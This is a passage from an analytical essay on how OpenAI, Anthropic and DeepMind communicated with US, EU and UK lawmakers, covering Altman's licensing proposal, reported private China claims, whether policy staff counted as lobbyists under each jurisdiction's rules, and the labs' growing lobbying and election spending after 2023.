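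Altman came closer to the behaviour the critics describe. At his Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind and asked what his biggest nightmare was, and Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman did say he feared the industry might cause significant harm to the world, but he did not volunteer the word "extinction". Two weeks later he, Hassabis and Amodei signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

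### From more information to licences

At that hearing, Altman asked for much stricter rules than any OpenAI witness had before. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Companies would have to test these models internally and externally before release and publish the results. Experts from many organisations would keep the standards up to date, and governments would try to apply the system worldwide, perhaps with an international oversight body.

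He did not say in writing where the threshold should be or who would issue the licences. When a senator asked him what he would do, he said he would create a new agency that could issue licences and take them away. Brockman had told the House in 2018 that no new agency was needed.

Altman departed from the order Clark had recommended in 2019, which put information before regulation. His proposal to make tests compulsory would have fitted that order if the tests had existed, but most of them did not yet. NIST had published its voluntary framework only four months earlier, and Altman wrote that OpenAI was still researching how to apply it to its own models. He was asking the government to start designing licences while the measuring was at an early stage, which is defensible if one expects the technology to move quickly.

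The capability threshold is harder to reconcile with OpenAI and Microsoft's 2020 objections to performance limits in export controls. Altman's flexible standards might have kept a limit from going out of date, but they did not address the problem that the same capability can be used for good and bad ends.

The White Paper and the licensing proposal also placed duties on different companies. The exemption OpenAI wanted in Brussels would have left most duties with its customers, while in Washington Altman wanted duties to fall on the developer, whatever its customers did. The two positions are compatible if GPT-3 was below the threshold he had in mind, and it probably was. A company can reasonably want few rules for ordinary models and many for extremely capable ones. But OpenAI did not offer the EU a capability threshold in September 2022, when officials were looking for a way to regulate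 general-purpose systems.

Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing system in September 2023, but Congress did not enact it. Altman had supported licensing, but his position had changed by May 2025, when he returned to the Senate for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing and had questioned Brockman about Skynet in 2016, asked about a European-style system in which the government approves AI in advance. Altman said it would be disastrous. Brockman had given Congress a one-line definition of AGI in 2018, but Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, called it "a weakly defined term".

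### China, in public and in private

In public, the labs brought up competition with China mostly in Washington, and mostly to ask for money. Brockman did so briefly in 2016, and Clark in more detail in 2022. Clark told senators that China had published more AI papers than the United States in 2021 and had filed more patents than any other country. American papers still received more citations, but the gap was shrinking. In closing remarks partly written by an AI, he warned that China "continues to close the gap".

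The labs made no comparable argument in the British and EU records, which is unsurprising because Parliament and the Commission were not trying to defend a national lead over China. Altman did not name China in his 2023 written testimony either, though he wanted the United States to stay "in the lead on AI".

Reporting from 2026 suggests that Altman had used China quite differently in private. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated him for *The New Yorker*, and the podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) covered how he had presented OpenAI to investors, regulators and world leaders. According to Landymore's summary, *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan to Pit World*, Altman began telling US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions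 of dollars of government money to keep pace. When they asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." An official who looked into the claim concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch". *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) added that Altman repeated the claim at several meetings and promised evidence but never provided it.

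Neither summary includes a denial of the China claim. The official's judgement is one person's view of conversations almost nine years earlier, and it does not prove that Altman invented the project, since he may have been repeating a rumour. In July 2017 China published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That plan would have made such a rumour easier to believe, but it was public and covered AI in general.

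The same investigation described a "countries plan" that OpenAI's leaders discussed in 2017. Page Hedley, a policy and ethics adviser, had suggested ways to avoid an AI arms race, but Brockman reportedly proposed instead that OpenAI play powers such as China and Russia against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war. Clark described the idea as "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". OpenAI called this account "ridiculous", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against*, and said its staff had at most held high-level discussions about frameworks to encourage cooperation between countries. *The New Yorker*, which had reviewed documents from the time, reported that executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees talked about resigning.

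This is better evidence than an earlier account from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Al-Sibai reported that he said he had heard about a bidding war "from multiple people". But it is evidence about an internal discussion, and none of these accounts includes a claim that OpenAI offered the plan to a government.

If the reports are right, Brockman's warning to the House in June 2018 about a military arms race was the opposite of what he had suggested inside the company a year before. He may have changed his mind. OpenAI also warned in its April 2018 Charter against a race that left no time for safety. Altman's reported approach to the officials is harder to fit with Brockman's public testimony, because he gave Congress no evidence of a Chinese AGI project, even though it would have been highly relevant to a hearing on AGI. Kanchwala wrote that Altman stressed urgency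 and national competition to government officials, and careful international coordination to people concerned about safety.

### Why the messages differed

Perhaps the witnesses just answered the questions they were asked. In that case the subject should change with the hearing, even when the witness and the technology stay the same. This happened in June 2019, when Clark discussed fake videos with one committee and biased software with another 13 days later. The subject of the hearing also helps to explain why he did not bring up AGI in 2022. The Senate had called that hearing to discuss computing and research funding, and his fellow witnesses included specialists in quantum computing and blockchain. Altman proposed rules for AI in 2023, at a hearing on that subject.

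But a hearing's subject does not determine what a witness asks for. Whittaker and Clark heard the same questions in June 2019, and Whittaker asked for legislation while Clark did not. The explanation is weaker still for written filings, because OpenAI chose to make alignment the main subject of its comment to NIST and chose which parts of the AI Act to discuss with the EU.

Another possibility is that the labs changed their message because AI improved and they learned more about it. If so, their warnings and requests for regulation should have increased over time, at roughly the same pace in every capital. Altman's proposal partly fits this explanation, because he could describe tests of GPT-4 that had no equivalent in the White Paper. The tests included a search by outside experts for dangerous information about weapons, and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, assessed whether the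 model could carry out certain actions on its own. Brockman's testimony fits badly, because he said more about AGI in 2018 than Clark did four years and several generations of models later.

The timing of GPT-4 also fits this explanation poorly. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and improving the model after developing it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, so it must have had the model by mid-September 2022, the month it sent the EU a paper about GPT-3 and DALL·E. Its leaders already knew they had something stronger than the system they were describing to officials, though the tests could still have changed their minds over the winter.

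If commercial interests shaped the labs' positions, OpenAI would have been more willing to accept binding rules before it started selling GPT-3 in June 2020 than afterwards, and it would have resisted the rules that would cost it most. The White Paper fits this prediction very well, but the earlier testimony doesn't, because OpenAI asked for no binding rules on developers between 2016 and 2019, when it had nothing to sell. Altman's proposal doesn't fit well either, since by May 2023 OpenAI had ChatGPT and billions of dollars from Microsoft. Anthropic moved in the same unexpected direction. It asked for no binding rules in 2022, when it had no product, but *Anthropic urges US Congress to impose AI transparency rules, industry tax* (Whitford, 2025) reported that its co-founders were urging Congress to regulate their industry and possibly tax it to soften the effect of job losses.

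The commercial explanation could still hold if licences protect established companies. OpenAI already tested its models, hired outside experts and published some results, so a licence might have cost it less than it would have cost a new competitor. This is plausible, but it makes the explanation much harder to test. If resisting regulation and asking for it both count as self-interest, almost anything a company says will fit. Details of Altman's proposed licence would help, but he left most of its requirements open.

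May 2023 offers a better comparison because OpenAI's models and products did not change during the month. Altman asked the Senate to consider licences, then warned that OpenAI might leave Europe over the AI Act. The EU had a draft with specific duties and penalties, while the Senate had no bill. A company risks little by supporting regulation before anyone has written it, and objects once its lawyers can read the clauses. That accounts for the contrast between Brussels and Washington better than the other explanations do. It does not explain why OpenAI's witnesses held back from supporting regulation before 2020, when general support would have carried just as little risk. Few members of Congress were asking for such rules then, but many were by 2023, and a company that opposed all regulation would probably have found it harder to get them to listen.

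## Were the policy staff acting as researchers, advisers or lobbyists?

The policy staff did all three jobs, sometimes in the same document. Very little of this work counted as lobbying under American law, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a registered lobbyist in Washington before 2023. That was probably lawful, because the law exempts testimony, replies to consultations and much else. But officials had to work out for themselves how far the staff were speaking as scholars and how far as company representatives.

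### Clark's posts and his footnotes

Clark, who had been OpenAI's communications director and then its policy director, listed three affiliations at the top of his Senate testimony in September 2022. He represented Anthropic as a co-founder, helped to run the AI Index, a university project, as co-chair, and advised the administration as a member of the National AI Advisory Committee.

He had also helped to produce a good part of his evidence. His figures on Chinese and American papers and patents came from the AI Index. He told senators that Chinese teams had written 58 percent of the top papers on re-identification, which means recognising the same person on different security cameras. His source was a 2021 paper he had co-written for CSET, the Georgetown research centre. When he wrote that AI had "well-documented risks", he cited the report on malicious uses of AI, which he had also co-written.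 He supported his point about unexpected abilities with *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, which he wrote with Ganguli and others at Anthropic.

Clark's footnotes gave titles and web addresses but no authors, so a senator could easily have taken all of this for independent research. He disclosed his role at the AI Index and mentioned that he had worked at OpenAI when it published its paper on GPT-3, but he did not say that he had co-written the other works. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and anyone who opened the links would have seen his name. But a committee weighing his case for more measurement might have wanted to know how much of the supporting evidence he had co-written.

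Citing one's own work is very common, and companies are not especially prone to it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments that organisations and individuals had sent to US agencies in 40 consultations on AI. Of 779 commenters, 55.8 percent had cited their own organisation's work at least once. Just 38 organisations made more than half of the self-citations, and only ten of those were businesses. The study covered comments, not testimony, and did not record whether commenters said that the work was theirs. Still, the practice is too common to show that Clark was acting as a lobbyist.

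He also disclosed more than some academics do. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* was a 2024 article by 17 prominent researchers. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), five of them had ties to for-profit companies, including Meta, that the article did not mention.

In 2018 Clark had been more explicit about where his ideas came from. He told the House that he helped to produce the AI Index, and that this work had strongly influenced his thinking about what the government should do. He presented the report on malicious uses as something OpenAI had published with others. He also offered to organise a workshop in Washington, where officials could tell researchers which misuses of AI they worried about. The workshop would have been useful research, and would also have introduced OpenAI to people who might one day regulate it.

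### Brundage and Harding

Miles Brundage was the first author of that report on malicious uses, and most of his later work at OpenAI was research. Yet he said he left in 2024 partly because he wanted to be more independent. In his farewell post he wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation you belong to, and that people were right to question policy ideas from industry because of financial conflicts of interest. He thought he had probably been somewhat biased himself. He also said that OpenAI's review of staff publications had become too restrictive for him, although he accepted that a company needs some limits.

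Brundage's admission of bias is unusually good evidence, because he had little to gain by making it and had seen the work from inside for six years. It is limited, though, because he was describing his whole time at OpenAI, and the restrictions that led him to leave may have come mostly after ChatGPT, when far more people were reading what the company published.

Verity Harding combined the roles at DeepMind by design. She ran the policy team, co-founded the ethics unit and sat on the OECD's expert network, so officials who read the unit's research or heard her views at the OECD were dealing with the person responsible for DeepMind's public policy. Her employer was public knowledge, and both governments and companies expected the network to include people from industry.

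DeepMind also had ties to many of the researchers who might have criticised it. In an interview for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, one academic recalled standing in a small circle of people at a conference on fairness in AI, all of them very critical of corporate influence, and asking how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large share of them had. This is only an anecdote about one group, and the ties had not stopped these people from being critical.

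### What American law counted as lobbying

The U.S. *Lobbying Disclosure Act* defines a "lobbying contact" as a spoken or written communication, on behalf of a client or employer, to certain officials about legislation, rules, federal programmes or government policy. These officials include every member of Congress and nearly all congressional staff. In the executive branch, they are mainly White House officials, political appointees and senior military officers. Most of the scientists and standards experts at NIST are career employees, so a lab could brief them repeatedly without making a lobbying contact.

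The Act then exempts several kinds of communication that would otherwise count:

- testimony to a congressional committee, and anything a witness submits for the record of a hearing
- replies to a public notice asking for comments
- written answers to an official's request for specific information
- contributions to the work of a federal advisory committee

These exemptions cover almost everything OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have said to the US government before 2023. They are sensible enough, since most of these communications are already public. But the exemption for requested information also covers private ones, since an official can ask for a memo by telephone and nobody has to publish the answer.

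A person who makes lobbying contacts counts as a "lobbyist" only if they make more than one and spend at least 20 percent of their time for that employer or client on lobbying over three months. Suppose a policy director works 60 days in that period and spends 11 of them meeting senators and preparing for the meetings. That is 18 percent, so the director does not have to register. A twelfth day would bring the figure to 20 percent. An organisation with its own lobbyists also needn't register unless it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, according to the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). The spending threshold was slightly lower before 2025.

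The dual role matters most for the time limit. Research and background work count towards the 20 percent only if the staff intend, when they do it, to use it in lobbying contacts, so research done for its own sake and later shown to a senator doesn't count. Clark and Ganguli wrote *Predictability and Surprise* partly for policymakers, and Anthropic's staff then briefed officials on it. Whether the months they spent on the paper count as lobbying depends on what they intended at the time. Outsiders can't check that, and a company has every reason to resolve doubts in its own favour.

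Clark's talk to the Congressional AI Caucus, a group of members interested in AI, is the hardest of his known contacts to classify. It was probably not a lobbying contact if he only explained how models behave and showed Claude's weaknesses, but it probably was if he recommended his plan for government monitoring. Even in that case, the talk may have been exempt as a speech made available to the public, because he published his slides. A lobbying contact would have made him a lobbyist only if he also made others and spent at least 20 percent of his time on lobbying, and only Anthropic would know how he divided his time.

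### Brussels and London

The European Union's Transparency Register, which the Commission, Parliament and Council share, has a broader definition and no time threshold. Under the rules in force since July 2021, it covers anything an organisation does to influence EU policy or legislation, including replies to consultations, which don't count in Washington, as well as meetings, position papers and proposed amendments.

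The European system is also weaker because registration is not a general legal duty. The institutions require it for certain activities, chiefly meetings with commissioners, their closest advisers and the heads of the Commission's departments. In 2022 a company could meet more junior officials without registering, so OpenAI's three employees did not need to register first if they met only such officials that June.

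OpenAI's White Paper fits the European definition of lobbying well, because it proposed changes to a draft law. The company later said that EU policymakers had asked for the paper. The rules exempt replies to direct and specific requests for facts, data or expertise, which could cover OpenAI's description of how it screened GPT-3's customers. The exemption is much less likely to cover the paper's replacement wording for Annex III, which was advocacy regardless of who asked for it.

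Britain's lobbying register is the narrowest. It covers only consultants, and only their contacts with ministers and permanent secretaries, the top civil servants in each department. It would not have applied when DeepMind's founders received members of a Commons committee in June 2016, for two reasons: the founders were speaking for their own company, and their guests were not ministers.

The table applies each country's rules to a known contact.

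| Contact | Relevant rule | Did it count as lobbying? |
|---|---|---|
| Clark's testimony to the US Senate, 2022 | US exemption for testimony | No |
| OpenAI's comment to the US patent office on copyright | US exemption for replies to public notices | No |
| Clark's work on the National AI Advisory Committee | US exemption for advisory committees | No |
| Clark's talk to the Congressional AI Caucus | US definition of a lobbying contact | Possibly, if he recommended a policy |
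| OpenAI's White Paper to EU officials, 2022 | EU coverage of position papers and amendments | Yes, apart from any facts officials had requested |
| DeepMind's meeting with MPs, 2016 | UK coverage of consultants who contact ministers or top officials | No |

### When the labs registered

Anthropic was the first of the two younger labs to appear in the American lobbying register. It hired two outside lobbying firms in January 2023, about four months after Clark's Senate testimony, and paid them $280,000 that year, according to *Anthropic adds first in-house lobbyist* (Oprysko, 2024). One of the lobbyists had previously worked for Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic's own *Lobbying Registration* (2024) took effect on 19 March 2024. Its first in-house lobbyist was Rachel Appleton, who had worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee and the Justice Department.

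OpenAI was slower to register, although it was much better known. It still had not registered on 20 June 2023, a month after Altman proposed licences to the Senate, according to Politico Pro's *Companies leaping into AI lobbying fray* (2023). The law firm DLA Piper had helped Altman prepare for that hearing in the spring, but *OpenAI registers to lobby* (2023) gives 2 October as the date the firm began lobbying for the company. Helping a witness prepare does not by itself require registration, because testimony is exempt. It counts as lobbying activity only if it also supports contacts that are not exempt.

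That autumn OpenAI registered its first in-house lobbyist, Chan Park, who came from Microsoft. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Akin Gump to Lobby in DC on ‘Hard’ Regulation Task* reported that, judging by federal disclosures, OpenAI had not lobbied Congress before the last quarter of 2023. By then its staff had testified at six congressional hearings in seven years. Both statements are accurate, which shows how little of a company's contact with Congress the lobbying register covers.

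DeepMind's staff could work under the registration of Google, which had been lobbying in Washington long before it bought DeepMind. Germany's lobbying register opened in 2022. OpenAI's first entry in it dates from 12 April 2024, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026).

### The case for policy staff who do both

The policy staff had a good argument for combining these roles, since few others could tell officials what the largest models could do. An adviser who had never seen such a model would have been more independent but less useful. Even Wei and colleagues, who write about the danger of industry influence, think that some participation by companies is unavoidable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical knowledge they lack.

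In a 2023 comment, Clark wrote that Anthropic's policy team generally aimed to give "impartial, technically informed advice", including facts unfavourable to Anthropic, such as the very significant safety concerns with large models. Breaking Claude's safeguards in front of members of Congress fits that description.

Clark's other reason for giving advice was that officials would later give more weight to labs that had "showed up" early. This is compatible with his first reason, since people often earn trust by giving honest advice. But good lobbyists also build trust this way, because they depend on their reputations and usually get fewer meetings after misleading an official. Clark was candid about this motive, to his credit. It still means that Anthropic expected to gain influence from advice it called impartial.

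His example of an unfavourable fact is weaker than it looks, because warnings about large models also gave officials a reason to listen to Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI to start a company focused on safety. A harder test is whether the team raised options that could have hurt the company, such as a legal duty to let outsiders examine its models. Clark did not raise that option with the Senate in 2022.

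He also described a team that did research and then promoted it. The policy staff had helped with a paper on red teaming, which means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its faults. Clark called the method "shovel ready" and a great idea to push to policymakers. It was a good idea, and red teaming later became a legal requirement in Europe for the largest models. Still, people who helped develop a method are poorly placed to judge it impartially when they tell a government that it works.

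Clark's comment listed briefings, formal comments, talks and research, but did not mention Anthropic's outside lobbying firms. He wrote it under an essay that the company published in March 2023, two months after hiring those firms. The question was about the policy team, so he had some excuse for leaving the lobbyists out, but a reader who wanted to know how Anthropic dealt with governments would have come away with an incomplete picture.

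### Honest brokers and advocates

Clark told Axios that Anthropic wanted to be an honest broker. The political scientist Roger Pielke uses that phrase more strictly, to mean an expert who widens the range of policies that officials can consider. He calls an expert who argues for a particular policy an issue advocate, and one who answers questions of fact but leaves the choice of policy to others a science arbiter.

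By that standard Clark was an advocate for much of the time, including in the interview itself. He sounded like an arbiter when he said he was uneasy about how much more Anthropic knew than lawmakers did. But he then listed policies he thought essential: money for NIST and public computing, clarity on fair use and copyright in training AI, and a law giving people the right to know when they are talking to an AI system. Clarity on copyright would help any company in Anthropic's position. His 2022 Senate testimony was also advocacy, since he recommended three investments and discussed no alternatives. He came closest to Pielke's broker in 2018, when he told the House not to rely on witnesses like himself.

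Tran and colleagues applied the same scheme to the comments they collected. For comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. The researchers call this clear evidence that businesses act as issue advocates. The evidence is weaker than they claim, because a comment can cite 50 sources in favour of a single policy, and the data do not show which policies each comment supported. The finding does count against the common worry that companies are trying to overwhelm regulators with technical literature, since they would then cite more of it than everyone else.

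### The case against

An honest adviser can still cause problems. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how lawmakers who know they lack expertise seek it from the dominant companies that have it, which also have interests of their own.

To study how companies use that position, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included one current and one former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials talk about, as an important way the industry influences policy. Ordinary advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academic research in ten, and the selective release of information in nine.

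The most serious charge against the labs' earlier work is that it set the agenda. The former staffer said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have better figures than anyone else and can produce more of them. The staffer thought that people who argue with a company about its own statistics tend to feel they are losing. Clark's most persistent request, for more measurement, would have moved much of the debate to questions where companies have this advantage. An AI ethics researcher added that companies influence which measurements people consider important, so a narrow score can be treated as a measure of a wider harm.

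Yet Clark wanted NIST and universities to do much of the measuring, which would have reduced the labs' advantage. The remedies Wei and colleagues suggest for industry influence include public investment in AI infrastructure and full funding for NIST, and Clark had asked the Senate for almost exactly these in 2022. A company and its critics sometimes want the same thing for different reasons, so the content of a request does not show whether the person making it is a lobbyist.

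Control of information is harder to defend, at least in OpenAI's case. The experts complained that companies publish good news and hold back what might hurt them, and one pointed out that OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. The White Paper described GPT-3 when OpenAI must already have had GPT-4. Commercial secrecy is normal, and no rule required OpenAI to mention an unreleased model. But officials deciding how to regulate general-purpose systems would have wanted to know about it, and they had nobody else to ask.

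Academics who depend on a company's computers or models may choose research that suits it, even if nobody tells them to. Several of the experts thought this was happening. Dependence can also affect officials, since some government posts rely on outside funding. The public computing that Clark requested in 2022 would have made researchers less dependent on companies like his.

The former staffer also gave what may be the fairest description of the dual role, though it concerned a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange had sent former government officials to a congressional hearing, where they offered "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and material that suited the company's goals. Listeners without expertise cannot easily tell the two apart, and the witnesses may not be able to either.

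The interviews can show what well-informed outsiders believed in early 2024, but they can't show how often companies did these things or whether they worked. The researchers did not choose their experts at random, and they excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They also showed each person a table of possible mechanisms before asking which mattered, which may have prompted some answers. The experts were mostly describing Washington after ChatGPT, when companies had far more reason to press their case than in 2018.

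Wei and colleagues also define regulatory capture carefully, as industry influence causing a policy that goes against the public interest. Most of their experts did not think that American AI policy met this definition. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) uses the term more loosely, and gives OpenAI's White Paper as its most recent example. But asking for a favourable rule is not capture unless the company gets it, and the EU's legislators rejected some of what OpenAI wanted.

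*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) takes a harsher view of the industry. It lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. Companies' claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. News articles tend to cover conflict more than routine briefings, so the count is better evidence of the arguments companies make in public than of their success.

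### The money since 2023

The labs now lobby on a far larger scale than they used to. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarised the *Financial Times*. Anthropic's spending was about 25 times its 2023 rate. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic overtook the chipmaker Nvidia in the second quarter. The largest technology companies still spend more. Google spent about $6.5 million in the same six months, and Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

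These figures slightly exaggerate the change, because the labs' earlier policy work also cost money but appeared in no register. But the kind of person doing the work has changed too. OpenAI's policy staff in 2019 included a former journalist and several researchers. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) described OpenAI recruiting lobbyists from Meta, TikTok and Google and modelling its work on political campaigns. In total, more than 3,500 federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, according to a count by the consumer group Public Citizen that TechCentral.ie reported. That was 170 percent more than three years earlier, which implies that about 1,300 were already working on AI in 2022, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had any.

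The largest sums now go to elections, which the labs stayed out of before 2023. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a political committee that supports candidates who favour AI regulation, according to Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. That is more than 11 times what the company spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. Brockman is one of the backers of a rival group, Leading the Future. The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress, where groups linked to Anthropic spent about $10 million supporting Alex Bores, who lost.

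Some members of Congress told Earle that Anthropic was using safety as a pretext for rules that would hold back its competitors. Competition came up in only three of the 17 interviews in the 2024 study, and most of the experts then expected companies to push for weak rules or none. Anthropic may well believe that the rules it wants are necessary, since Clark warned about the dangers of large models when the company had nothing to sell. But any member of Congress who asks Anthropic for an impartial briefing can now find out that Public First Action has spent roughly $100,000 on an advertisement praising Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat who supports government oversight of AI.
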